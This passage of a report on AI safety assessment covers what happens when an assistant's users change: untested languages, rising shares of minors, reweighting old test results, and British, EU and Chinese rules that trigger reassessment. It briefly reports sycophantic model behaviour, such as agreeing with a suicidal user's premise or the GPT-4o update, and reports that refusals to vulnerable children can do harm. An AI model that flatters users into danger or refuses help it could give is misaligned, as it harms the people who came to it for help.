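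Even a perfect refusal score would be only part of the evidence that a safety case about self-harm needs. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out that most benchmarks count refusals and miss cases where a model goes along with a user's dangerous premise. If someone writes that their family would be better off without them, there is no request to refuse, but the assistant could do harm by agreeing.

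### What developers publish about languages

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, and 99.53% of the model's responses in the app were harmless. Anthropic's card for the model names these languages, which many developers don't do, but the figure combines all seven. If each language had the same number of prompts, the model could have failed 3.3% of the time in Hindi and never in the others, and the overall result would be the same.

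Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) has a line for multilingual safety that gives only the change from the previous model, so a reader can't tell whether the model is safe in any particular language.

For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimated how often the model would break its rules across the observed mix of ChatGPT conversations. It estimated that 99.9534% of outputs would comply with the harassment rule. This average is a sensible way to describe risk for existing users, but a small new group barely changes it. If 1% of outputs were in a new language and 1% of those broke the rule, more than twenty times the average rate, overall compliance would fall only to about 99.944%.

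### ChatGPT Go in India

India was already ChatGPT's second-largest market in August 2025, when OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Go, a cheap subscription, there. The number of paying subscribers in India more than doubled in a month, and OpenAI extended the plan to nearly 90 markets, according to TelecomTalk. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Giving Away Year of Free ChatGPT to Lure More India Users* (2025) reported that anyone in India who signed up from 4 November would get a free year of Go. The first of those free years have now ended. Subscriptions renew at 399 rupees a month unless users cancel, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026), so the mix of users on the plan is probably changing again.

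OpenAI's announcement, as reported in The Hitavada's *OpenAI’s big bet on India* (2025), covered price, message limits, image generation and file uploads. The main public safety evidence was the system card for GPT-5, the model behind Go at the time. OpenAI states there that its tests of disallowed content cover multiple languages, but it reports the results by type of harm, not by language. OpenAI does not seem to have published safety results for Hindi, Tamil or Bengali, a check of Indian helplines, or an estimate of how many new users were minors, though it may have done some of this privately.

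A later promise also depends on how well OpenAI's software handles Indian languages. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would show ads to users of its free and Go plans in India, but not alongside sensitive topics such as health and mental health (Gupta, 2026, *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers*). To keep that promise, OpenAI has to recognise a conversation about depression in every language its Indian users write in.

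### A minimum test for a new country

Suppose the invented developer plans to launch in Brazil. The table sets out a minimum test, with invented numbers.

| Check | Who does it | What the developer needs before going further |
|---|---|---|
| 300 conversations about self-harm in Brazilian Portuguese | Native speakers write them; two Brazilian counsellors grade each one | No encouragement of self-harm |
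| 300 dangerous and 300 harmless messages, including slang | Youth workers and people who treat addiction | The filter performs about as well as it does in English |
| Crisis referrals | Someone in Brazil calls every number | Each number connects to the right service at the hours the assistant gives |
| Local hazards and laws | A lawyer and specialists in child protection and public health | A list of anything missing from the original assessment |
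| First stage of the launch | 10,000 users, with reviewers who read Portuguese | Correct referrals and no backlog for four weeks |

Translating the English prompts is a reasonable start because it allows a direct comparison, but the translations need adapting. Lee and colleagues had native speakers replace American institutions and places with Korean equivalents, then translate the result back into English to check that the request hadn't changed. An unadapted prompt may test nothing. Vij and colleagues describe one about copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* that made no sense to the Canadian team grading the Cantonese answers, because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada. Even adapted prompts start from American ideas, so Brazilians should write at least half of the conversations from scratch.

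The developer also needs human graders. In the joint exercise, the AI judge's grades differed from those of human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. Often the model gave a warning followed by the harmful content, and the judge marked the answer as acceptable. An AI judge with errors of that size can't establish that the failure rate is below 1%. Graders need to know local manners too, because refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid a direct "no".

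If the assistant failed in 1% of Portuguese conversations, it would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 300 in the test. Passing all 300 therefore only lets the developer claim a failure rate below about 1% in Portuguese, whereas the original English test, with no failures in 5,000 conversations, supported a limit of about 0.06%. The developer should write the weaker claim into the safety case or run more conversations.

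In four weeks, the first stage of the launch can show the developer whether real people use slang that the filter misses, whether referrals reach them and whether reviewers keep up. It can't measure the harm rate, because at 1 harmful event per 100,000 users a week, 10,000 users would produce about one event every ten weeks. Outside testers can find other problems. In late 2024, Singapore's government and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence held a red-teaming challenge across several Asia-Pacific cultures and languages. Singapore AISI describes it as the first of its kind.

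If Brazilian users have already arrived, the developer can't stage a launch there. It can still run the same checks and, while they are under way, answer questions about self-harm only with a translated referral, as its record of assumptions requires. It can also require partners' products to pass the referral and slang checks before they open in a new country, and give partners standing instructions that they may not weaken.

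### Cost, delay and access

A crude automated test takes little time or equipment. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes running 100 harmful requests through Llama 3.1 in English and five other languages, including Hindi and Yoruba, in about two hours on a consumer computer. Software did both the translation and the grading. The researchers had to discard the quarter of the prompts that asked for copyrighted text, since the model "passed" them in Yoruba only because it could not write fluent Yoruba lyrics.

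Human work costs more. If each of the 300 self-harm conversations takes 15 minutes to write and two graders each spend ten minutes on it, the work takes 175 hours and costs $7,000 at an assumed $40 an hour. Repeating this for 90 countries would cost $630,000, before the slang tests and legal advice. OpenAI could easily afford that, but a company with a small team and users in 90 countries might not. It could start with the countries where it has the most users and keep the restricted crisis response in the others.

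The case against waiting is strongest where people have few alternatives. *Between Help and Harm* reports that nearly half the world's population lives in countries with fewer than one psychiatrist per 100,000 people. ChatGPT's adoption was growing fastest in the poorest countries in 2025. If a careful developer turns people away, they may instead use small open models, which have the largest gaps between languages.

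But the shortage of psychiatrists is also a reason for care, because someone who gets a bad answer is less likely to have a professional who can correct it. The checks in the table need not delay an announced launch for long. They would take perhaps two months, including the first stage, and most can run while the company arranges payments and marketing. Waiting until the assistant was equally safe in every language would keep people out for years, with little benefit to those who wanted help with homework or a job application. Testing the crisis response first and opening ordinary uses sooner seems a better compromise.

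Referring suicidal users to a helpline works less well in a country that has no reliable one. A referral-only response would leave those users without help, so the developer has to find another service that can take their calls, or test the assistant's own crisis conversations much more thoroughly before launching there.

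## Deciding when a change in users calls for a new assessment

Suppose the invented assistant's monitoring shows that minors have passed 5% of weekly users, a change the developer has promised to respond to. The developer can first confirm that the shift is real, then find the claims in the safety case that depend on the failed assumption. Next, it can judge how severe the harm could be and then how often it would occur, before deciding how much of the assessment to redo. It can introduce interim protections at any point, and for the gravest harms it should do so before confirming the shift.

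### The decision, step by step

To confirm a shift, the developer needs a second source, such as a known-age sample or a survey. Repeating the same measurement a week later is a poor check, because a classifier that has begun to flag parents will still be flagging them. The developer also needs a deadline for confirming the shift. Under the record of assumptions, minors could reach the 7.1% limit in only two months, so a month of checking would use up half that time. One workable rule is to treat an alarm as real if staff can't show within two weeks that it is false.

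The record also lists the claims that rest on each assumption, but a change in users that breaks one assumption can also affect claims that rest on others. A million new teenagers would undermine the claim that test conversations resemble real ones. They might also fill the queue of flagged conversations, so the developer should recheck the claim about reading each one within 24 hours, even though that claim rests on a different assumption.

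Severity comes before frequency partly because it is quicker to judge. A child psychiatrist can read fifty conversations in a day and say what the worst of them could lead to, whereas measuring the harm rate for a new group takes weeks. User numbers alone can also be misleading. *Children's Risk Assessment Guidance and Children's Risk Profiles* (2025), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, describes two imaginary services. A support forum for people with eating disorders has 50,000 monthly British users and is high risk because it has a lot of content encouraging the illness. A travel search engine has 10 million users, but its risk is negligible because it has no plausible way of showing such content.

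However, severity alone isn't enough to decide, because a general-purpose assistant could contribute to a death in almost any group of users. The developer should also ask whether the new group makes a severe outcome more likely than before. If it does, the developer protects the group before counting how many users are in it. The developer can wait for the count when the worst likely outcome is a bad homework answer.

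How much of the assessment to redo depends mainly on whether the original list of hazards still fits. If no claim has failed, the developer records the alarm, the evidence and the date of the next check. If one or two claims have failed but the hazards are the same, the developer can repair those claims. A whole new assessment is needed when the new users bring hazards that nobody listed, or when harm is rising and no one can explain why. The table applies these criteria to the invented assistant.

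| What the developer finds | Decision | Protection meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier flags more users, but a known-age sample shows that the extra ones are adults | Record a false alarm and correct the error rates | Teenage content limits on flagged accounts until the sample is ready |
| Portuguese reaches 1.4% of conversations | Repair the claims about the self-harm filter and crisis referrals | A translated referral in reply to messages about self-harm |
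| Minors reach 12% of weekly users | Redo the assessment from the list of hazards onwards | Teenage content limits on every account that may belong to a minor |
| The harm rate climbs while every indicator stays within its limit | Redo the assessment, starting with who is being harmed | Tighter limits on the topics involved |

If the model hasn't changed, a new assessment can reuse test results that don't depend on the user, such as whether the model can write working malware.

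Interim protections should be quick to apply and easy to reverse, and each needs an end date. Without one, the developer may leave an untested restriction in place for years and never do the new assessment.

### What a false alarm costs

Suppose the classifier flags 11.6% of users. As in the earlier example, either minors now make up 7.9% of users, or they are still at 2% and the classifier now wrongly flags 10% of adults. The developer expects to need four weeks to find out which is true, and is considering putting teenage limits on all flagged accounts in the meantime. Assume that the limits cut the harm rate for minors from 8 to 4 per 100,000 a week.

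| Over four weeks | Minors really are at 7.9% | The classifier is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged minors who get the limits | 695,000 | 176,000 |
| Adults who get them by mistake | 460,000 | 980,000 |
| Harmful events prevented | about 111 | about 28 |
| Adults restricted per event prevented | about 4,100 | about 35,000 |

The limits prevent some harm even if the alarm is false, because some minors were using the assistant all along. Whether that justifies restricting nearly a million adults for a month depends on the harm. Preventing encouragement of suicide probably does, particularly if the limits apply only to conversations about self-harm. Limits meant to prevent exposure to swearing would be much harder to justify.

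False alarms will also be common if the developer tracks many indicators. If each of 20 indicators has a 1% probability of crossing its limit by chance in any week, the developer should expect about ten false alarms a year. If real shifts happen twice a year, only about one alarm in six is real. Raising every limit would reduce the number of alarms but delay the real ones. It is better to start with a quick check, such as a one-day comparison with a second source, and keep the more demanding work for alarms that the check does not rule out.

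### Britain's test of who actually uses a service

British law has one of the few explicit triggers for reassessment when users change. The *Online Safety Act 2023* requires providers of search services, and of services that let users share content with one another, to carry out a children's access assessment. Under section 35, the provider must decide whether children can access the service. It may answer no only if it uses age verification or age estimation that normally keeps children out. If children can access the service, the provider must decide whether a significant number of them use it, or whether it is of a kind likely to attract a significant number.

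The number of children using a service can be significant in proportion to its British users, so a small service with mostly teenage users can't rely on its size to claim that the number is insignificant. The provider must also judge the number from evidence about who actually uses the service, so terms that bar under-18s aren't enough to show that few children use it. According to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), 80% of UK children now use chatbots, compared with two-thirds of adults. These figures don't give the share of children on any one assistant, but the provider of a general-purpose assistant would struggle to argue that its kind of product doesn't attract them.

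Section 36 governs when the provider must repeat the exercise. It must do so at least once a year, and also:

- before any significant change to a relevant part of the service's design or operation
- in response to evidence that its age checks have become less effective
- in response to evidence of a significant increase in the number of children using the service.

The last two cover drift, including the case where teenagers learn to fool an age check. But under section 36(2) of the Act, none of these duties applies to a service that the law treats as one children are likely to use. Once a provider accepts that children are there, it has a different set of duties, and the explicit trigger for a new assessment when the number of children increases no longer applies.

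The provider then has three months to complete a children's risk assessment. That would be too slow for the invented assistant if its share of minors rose from 5% by one percentage point a month, because the share would pass the 7.1% limit before the deadline. After the assessment, the provider must take appropriate steps to keep it up to date, and must carry out a new one before making any significant change to the service. Ofcom can fine a provider that fails to do an adequate assessment up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

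According to Ofcom's guidance, one sign of a significant change is that it alters the kind of users the provider expects, particularly their age groups or the number of children. Other signs are that it materially affects a vulnerable group or the safeguards put in place after the last assessment. A fairly minor change to a large service may be significant, while a small service would have to change much more. Ofcom also lists new growth strategies, since these can affect how fast the number of children using the service rises.

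All of these are changes that the provider proposes. A plan to market the assistant to schools would count. If teachers simply began to recommend it, the provider would have proposed no change and would have only the looser duty to keep its assessment up to date. That duty sets no numerical threshold, so the provider has to decide how large an increase in child users makes its old assessment out of date.

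Ofcom's table for rating risk comes closest to a numerical threshold. In it, having 100,000 to 1 million British children as monthly users is one sign of medium impact. In a worked example, Ofcom rates a video platform with more than 1 million as high risk for violent content, although violent videos are a small percentage of what people watch. If a tenth of the invented assistant's users were British, a rise in minors from 2% to 12% would increase its British child users from 20,000 to 120,000 a week, putting it in the medium band. Ofcom warns that user numbers are weaker evidence than signs of severe harm, but a provider in one of these bands needs robust evidence to claim a lower risk.

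Under the same guidance, the provider can focus the new assessment on the proposed change, but has to consider whether the change affects other parts of the service and may have to reassess all of it. This is similar to choosing between repairing a claim in a safety case and starting again.

### Which chatbots the British rules cover

These duties apply to an assistant only if it has certain features. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the Act covers a chatbot if it lets people share content with other users or searches more than one website or database, and that services publishing pornography must keep children out. A chatbot that does none of these things, and talks only to one user at a time, is outside the Act. The invented assistant would be covered if it searched the web. If the developer removed web search, the same teenagers could still have the same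 conversations about self-harm, but the developer would no longer have a duty to count them.

Two laws passed in April 2026 could change this, but neither has yet, and the relevant powers in both depend on further regulations. The law firm Stephenson Harwood explains in *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) that the Crime and Policing Act lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to deal with illegal AI-generated content. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act lets them require services to restrict access for children below a chosen age.

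On 8 December 2026 the government began consulting on how to use the first power. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and ministers plan to put regulations before Parliament later that year. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) confirms that the Act still does not cover a standalone chatbot that neither searches the live internet nor lets users share its replies. Earlier in 2026, Ofcom investigated the social network X over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, but because of this gap it could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way.

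The proposals concern illegal content, so they could bring a standalone chatbot under the Act without making its provider check how many children use it. They may also fail to cover some harmful replies. The government describes encouragement of suicide and self-harm as illegal content, but Stephenson Harwood argues that chatbots can produce such material without breaking the current rules. Whichever is right, a flattering reply that leaves a depressed teenager worse off would probably be lawful.

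### User access and changes of use in the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice sets out broader grounds for reassessing a model, and three parts of its *Safety & Security Chapter* are relevant to changes in users. Measure 1.2 requires developers that sign the Code to run lighter tests at suitable points in a model's life, which can be defined by user access, among other things. For example, a developer could commit to running a set of automated tests each time the number of users doubles. If the results are worrying, the developer must broaden the assessment or carry out a full one.

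Measure 5.1 lists staged access as a possible safeguard. A developer can begin with vetted users and admit more people as its monitoring allows. Measure 7.6 requires a developer to update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as a material change in how people use the model, has materially undermined the justification for releasing it. The update involves a full reassessment, but the developer can keep any parts of the old one that are still appropriate.

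The deadline depends on who caused the change. If the developer deliberately changes a model, it must finish the reassessment before releasing the new version. For other changes, it has "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of them, because no one can assess an unexpected change beforehand. But new users are already exposed to any risks during the reassessment, and the Code doesn't require interim protections just because use has changed. It requires the developer to act, by restricting or withdrawing the model if necessary, when it finds that the risks are unacceptable or foresees that they soon will be.

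Signatories also agree to consider current adoption rates when they identify risks, so a developer whose user base has grown steadily for a year can't easily claim that it didn't expect the next million users.

All of this applies only to systemic risks from the most capable models. The developer would have to update its report if a change in use made a cyberattack on a power grid more likely, but probably not if a few hundred more teenagers a year received dangerous diet advice.

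### Opening a restricted model to the public

Staged access produces the largest shift in users that a developer can plan. Suppose the hypothetical developer has a new model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. For six months, it offers the model only to 5,000 vetted security professionals, and none of them tries to misuse it. It then considers opening the model to all 10 million of its weekly users.

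The six months do provide evidence. The professionals may have found ways past the safeguards and reported them, and the developer will know how often the model refuses legitimate work. Neither result depends much on who the users are. But the developer has learned almost nothing about how often the public would attempt an attack. With no attempts among 5,000 people, the true rate could be as high as about 6 in 10,000 every six months. At that rate, 10 million people would make about 12,000 attempts a year. In the invented example based on the misuse safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the developer reached its limit at 20.

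Even that calculation is valid only if the public resembles the professionals, and vetting was meant to keep out people who might cause harm. The vetted group also contained no minors and probably nobody who used the security tool for companionship, so this period would provide no evidence for the claims about self-harm and emotional reliance.

The developer can add intermediate stages, but each must be large enough to test the claim. At the launch harm rate of 1.14 events per 100,000 users a week, a stage with 50,000 users would produce about two events in four weeks, and a harm rate twice as high would produce about five. Chance could easily account for that difference. With 500,000 users, the figures would be about 23 and 46, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. The people admitted at each stage also have to resemble those who will come later. A waiting list attracts enthusiasts,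 so the developer should choose at random from its existing users.

It is not entirely clear whether the EU Code requires a developer to reassess a model before opening it to the public. The Code requires reassessment before a deliberate change to the model, but opening access leaves the model the same. A developer could argue that only the model's use has changed, and that it therefore has a reasonable time afterwards to update its report. This reading would fit the Code's purpose poorly, since the developer chooses the opening date and can do the reassessment first. A developer that writes its own triggers for reassessment can avoid the argument by treating the removal of any access restriction as a change to the system.

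### Rules triggered by the number of users

Some rules use a head count to avoid judging whether a change is significant. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines, imposes extra duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first AI chatbot to receive this status. ChatGPT had a reported average of 159 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to March, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026).

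OpenAI must now assess and reduce several kinds of risk, including negative effects on minors and on users' physical and mental wellbeing, according to Euronext's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox adhere EU's very large platform rules*. It had four months to comply, so the duties take effect around the turn of the year. Unlike the Code, these duties cover the ordinary harms that matter most when the mix of users changes.

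But the trigger was slow, with designation coming about ten months after OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI had disclosed by October 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature alone had 120.4 million monthly users in the EU, more than two and a half times the threshold. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) explains that the Commission first had to decide whether a service that composes answers instead of listing links counts as a search engine. According to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* (2026), the Commission still hoped in February to finish by the end of March. Even when a numerical threshold settles how many users are enough, there can still be disagreement about which services it covers.

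China's threshold is far lower and applies to a narrower group of products. Its Interim Measures for human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a provider must carry out a safety assessment and send it to the provincial authorities before launching such a service or adding related features, when new technology changes the service significantly, and when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. It must also do so when security risks may affect national security or the public interest.

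The assessment has to cover the number of users, their ages and how long they spend on the service, as well as protections for minors and elderly people, so a provider has to find out something about its mix of users to complete it. The provincial authorities review the reports every year. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which is small compared with the British penalties, but the authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service.

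The Measures exclude question-answering tools, work assistants and educational services that don't involve continuing emotional interaction. The law firm Han Kun (2026) lists AI companions, virtual partners and psychological counselling as typical services that they cover. It is less clear whether they would cover a work assistant that people start to use as a companion. The product would be the same and the provider might not intend to offer emotional support, but the users would face the risks that the Measures address. In its own safety case, a developer would be safer classifying the assistant by how people use it.

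### What rules about a developer's own changes miss

| Rule | What counts when the developer changes something | What counts when the users change |
|---|---|---|
| British access assessment, for services that the law does not yet treat as likely to have child users | A significant change to design or operation | Evidence of many more children or weaker age checks; otherwise a yearly review |
| British children's risk assessment, for services that children are likely to use | A significant change to design or operation | A general duty to keep the assessment up to date |
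| EU Code of Practice, for systemic risks | A deliberate change to the model | A material change of use |
| EU Digital Services Act threshold | Nothing | 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| Chinese Measures, for human-like emotional services | A launch, a related new feature or a major technical change | 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users |

Suppose the invented assistant spreads through schools in one term. Minors rise from 2% to 12% of users, and enough adults leave that the total stays at 10 million. The developer has released nothing new, but the overall harm rate passes its limit and harmful events among minors increase sixfold.

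The European threshold has no effect, because 10 million users is too few and the total hasn't changed. The Chinese Measures don't apply to a general-purpose assistant, and the EU Code doesn't apply to ordinary harms. In Britain, the developer must reassess if the law hadn't already treated the assistant as likely to have child users. If it had, because the developer admitted at launch that some children used it, the developer has only the general duty to keep its assessment up to date. A more candid developer therefore has a vaguer trigger for reassessment, although it will already have assessed the risks to children once.

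A rule that requires a new assessment only at each release would miss changes in use that happen between releases. Growing use for personal advice made OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update more dangerous, but no release marked when that growth happened.

Release-based rules still have an advantage over head counts because they apply before anyone is exposed, and the developer always knows when a release is coming. Triggers based on shifts in the user population apply only afterwards and depend on measurement. A developer needs both, along with a scheduled reassessment date for changes that neither detects.

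Some outside events can also go in the calendar. Britain plans to ban children under 16 from certain social media, probably in spring 2027, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026). Some of those children may spend more time with chatbots instead, unless further rules restrict those too. That could raise an assistant's share of minors without any change by its developer, who can measure the share before the ban and again a month after it.

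### Reasons not to look

Requiring a new assessment only when there is evidence that the users have changed gives a developer a reason not to collect that evidence. Section 36 requires a new assessment "in response to evidence" of more children, and Measure 7.6 of the EU Code requires an update when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has weakened. A company that stops measuring its users' ages will find fewer grounds for either. The Digital Services Act also relies on companies to supply their user numbers. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) notes that the August designations were based on numbers that the services themselves had declared.

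Staff have their own reasons to discount signs that the user population has changed. Responding to an alarm may take a product team weeks and slow its growth, with no benefit to the team if the alarm proves false. These reasons can affect decisions even when no one lies, because a manager can ask for one more survey or accept the first innocent explanation for a rise in flagged accounts.

British law changes what providers may assume, so they gain less from not knowing who their users are. A provider without effective age checks can't conclude that children are unable to use its service. The yearly access assessment is due whether or not any evidence has turned up, and a service can meet the test because it is likely to attract children, even if nobody has counted them. In Ofcom's video platform example, the provider can't rule out users under 13, so it concludes that they are there and assesses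 the risk to them.

The invented developer can adopt the same principle. If nobody has updated an indicator for three months, the developer treats it as having crossed its limit and begins the agreed response, so neglecting a measurement has the same consequences for the product team as a bad result. Someone outside that team should also review the alarms it has dismissed as false, a few at a time, and check whether the stated reasons turned out to be correct.

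A small company that can't afford regular surveys can start with information it already holds. Ofcom expects every provider to consider such information, including complaints and user data, and asks for product testing, outside experts or new research where that isn't enough. If an assistant has a few thousand users, the company might find in an afternoon of reading support emails that half of them mention a teacher, a sign that students may be using it.

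## Assessing the risks to the new group

Minors now make up 12% of the hypothetical assistant's weekly users, and the developer has decided to redo its assessment. It first has to list the hazards again with teenagers in mind. Then it has to work out which old results it can keep, run new tests to replace the rest, and estimate how much harm to expect.

Leaving a hazard out of safety tests can hide a model's poor performance on it, as happened with GPT-5. When OpenAI released the model in August 2025, the standard safety tests didn't cover emotional reliance or mental health emergencies other than suicide. OpenAI added both that October and ran the new tests on the August model, which scored 27% on mental health and 51% on emotional reliance. An updated model scored 93% and 98%. The first scores were low partly because OpenAI had built the tests around cases its models handled badly, but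 the August model scored 87% on an equally selective test about intent to self-harm, which the standard tests already covered.

### Listing the hazards again

Assessors can find new hazards by starting from records of harm to the group. Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, a study of how child-safety experts judge chatbot answers. They identified risks from a collection of American child abuse and neglect cases and a memorial to children who died because of harms on social media. An AI research agent drafted 100 scenarios from these risks, and the researchers chose 12.

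In one scenario, a 14-year-old asks for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner. The same message from an adult would be harmless, so a developer that reused its hazard list for adults would not test for it. Other scenarios involve a child without enough food, a child whose parent may be abusing drugs and a young person planning to run away from home.

Some hazards depend on more than the user's age. Cha and colleagues describe research by Yu and colleagues in which parents and practitioners read young people's conversations with AI companions. Whether they judged a conversation harmful depended on conditions such as how much older the character in a romantic exchange seemed than the user. "Romantic roleplay" is therefore too broad an entry for a hazard list, because graders would need to know the ages of both the user and the character.

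A small developer can use OpenAI's published teen safety policies as a first draft and give them to a classifier as instructions. The first six cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. None of them covers self-harm, so the developer would have to write that policy itself.

### Tests for each stage of life

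*The Watchtower Imperative*, published in October 2026, proposes organising all such testing by the user's stage of life. It divides life into six stages and lists five factors that affect how much damage an AI system can do to someone:

- how well they understand what the system is and what its limits are
- how easily they can stop using it
- whether they are still learning the skill they hand over to it
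- how much money or authority they can commit on its advice
- how likely it is to replace their human relationships.

The proposal treats the second, third and fifth factors as elevated for 13- to 17-year-olds. These factors suggest hazards that a list of forbidden content would miss. For example, a student whose assistant writes their essays may never learn to write one, even though the assistant breaks no content rule.

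The proposal also includes a measure of coverage. A developer would make a grid of life stages and risks, then calculate the share of cells that have a test, a baseline and a threshold for raising an alert. This would quickly show if an assessment had forty tests for adults and none for people over 65, but not whether the tests were any good.

The evidence for the scheme is thin. It consists of earlier psychology research and a selection of reported incidents, some of them allegations in lawsuits, and nobody has tested whether organising evaluations this way finds more faults. The paper acknowledges that its factors aren't fully validated and that the incidents over-represent severe cases in rich Western countries. It rates four of the five factors as elevated in people over 65, more than at any other stage of life, but these are its own ratings, not measurements of injuries. The experiment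 by Kempermann and colleagues with client profiles gives better support to the more general claim that the same answer can be safe for one person and unsafe for another. A developer can use the five factors as questions when listing hazards, but shouldn't multiply harm rates by them.

### Sorting the old evidence

With a new list of hazards, the developer can go through its old results one at a time. The examples below are invented.

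| Old evidence | Does it apply to the new users? | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| The model failed to write working malware | Yes, whoever asks | Keeps the result |
| The model got 3% of medical facts wrong | The error rate does, but a teenager may be less likely to spot a mistake | Keeps the rate and reassesses the severity |
| 5,000 test conversations about medicines, of which 1,000 were typical of minors | Yes, if minors still ask the same things | Reweights the result |
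| 5,000 test conversations about self-harm, all typical of adults | Only to adults | Keeps it for adults and runs new tests for minors |
| Most adults said they would call the crisis line the assistant suggested | Unknown | Asks teenagers |

Reweighting means recalculating an overall result for a new mix of users without running new tests. Suppose the assistant gave unacceptable answers in 8 of the 4,000 adult conversations about medicines (0.2%) and 10 of the 1,000 conversations typical of minors (1%). With 2% minors, the overall failure rate is 0.98 × 0.2% + 0.02 × 1%, or about 0.22%. With 12% minors, it is 0.88 × 0.2% + 0.12 × 1%, or about 0.30%.

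The tests produced 18 failures in 5,000 conversations, a raw rate of 0.36%. That rate doesn't apply to either mix of users, because minors supplied a fifth of the test conversations, which doesn't match their share in either mix.

With only ten failures observed, the true rate for minors could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. That puts the overall rate between about 0.23% and 0.40%, even if the adult rate is exactly right. Minors have grown from 2% to 12% of users, so uncertainty about their rate now adds six times as much to the uncertainty in the total. The adult rate is still the larger source of uncertainty because it is estimated from only eight failures and adults are 88% of users.

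### When reweighting fails

Reweighting works only if the developer has tested the group before, the group still behaves as it did then, and the model and its safeguards haven't changed since.

The self-harm tests fail the first condition. The assistant had no failures with adults, but nobody measured its failure rate with minors, so the calculation lacks a failure rate for 12% of users. If the developer uses the adult rate for minors, the result is zero again, no matter how many teenagers join.

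A few tests barely help. If 10 of the 5,000 conversations had been typical of minors, and all 10 had gone well, the failure rate for minors could still be as high as 26%, which would put the overall rate at about 3%.

The second condition can fail even if the developer tested minors thoroughly. Perhaps the teenagers who used the assistant at launch were mostly 17-year-olds checking physics homework, while the newcomers are 13 and treat it as a friend. The developer can split minors by age and purpose and reweight the smaller groups, but each group then needs enough tests of its own.

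The developer can check for such changes at little expense by mixing 100 old test conversations with 100 recent ones that users have agreed to share, and asking raters to guess which are recent. Raters guessing at random would usually get between 43% and 57% right. If the raters do much better than that, the old tests no longer resemble real use, and the developer should run new ones.

### OpenAI's tests for users under 18

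OpenAI published its first dedicated results for minors on 6 August 2026 in *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for that month's update to ChatGPT. The table compares the two new models, Sol and Luna, with the June version of the model they replaced. A score of 1 would mean every answer met OpenAI's standards for teenagers.

| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
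| Age-restricted goods, services and dangerous challenges | 0.725 | 0.865 | 0.857 |
| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 | 0.810 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 | 0.927 |
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 | 0.867 |

Even the new models failed nearly one in five of the eating disorder cases. OpenAI took some of the hardest examples from real use and warns that the scores don't estimate how often failures happen, so this rate can't be applied to all teenagers who ask about food. Hard cases are good for finding faults and comparing models. To estimate harm, a developer needs a second set of cases that resembles ordinary use.

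OpenAI didn't disclose the number of cases, the ages they represent or the margins of error. It also reported no statistically significant differences between the new models and the old ones, which is surprising given the rise from 0.635 to 0.808 for eating disorders. On the usual test for independent samples, a difference that large would be significant with more than about 50 cases per model. Readers can't tell whether the category had fewer cases than that or OpenAI's statement was too broad.

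The six categories also leave out requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour, which OpenAI itself lists among the higher-risk areas for teenagers. None of the published scores covers this hazard.

Newer models have done better. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, with the largest gains on eating disorders and age-restricted goods. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that followed later that month, also beat its predecessor in all six. GPT-6 Luna beat its predecessor in five, and its decline in the sixth, self-harm, was not statistically significant.

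OpenAI tested Astra with its protections for minors switched on, so the results apply to teenagers whom the system identifies as minors. The hypothetical developer should also run its teenage test conversations through the adult version of its assistant, which undetected teenagers would get. Suppose the failure rate is 1% with the protections and 5% without, and age prediction identifies 88% of minors. The overall failure rate for minors is then 0.88 × 1% + 0.12 × 5%, or about 1.5%. The undetected 12% account for about two-fifths of the failures.

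### Why a refusal can be a poor answer

In July and August 2025, Cha and colleagues interviewed 19 American practitioners, including social workers, therapists and psychologists, who work with vulnerable young people. Each interview lasted about an hour. Each practitioner saw two or three of the 12 scenarios, with two real chatbot answers to each. They explained how they would respond to the child and whether each answer would leave the child better or worse off.

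The practitioners thought a refusal could do harm, whereas safety tests usually count one as a success. One practitioner called a refusal "a missed opportunity", and another worried that a lonely child who finally asks for help and gets none will conclude that asking is pointless.

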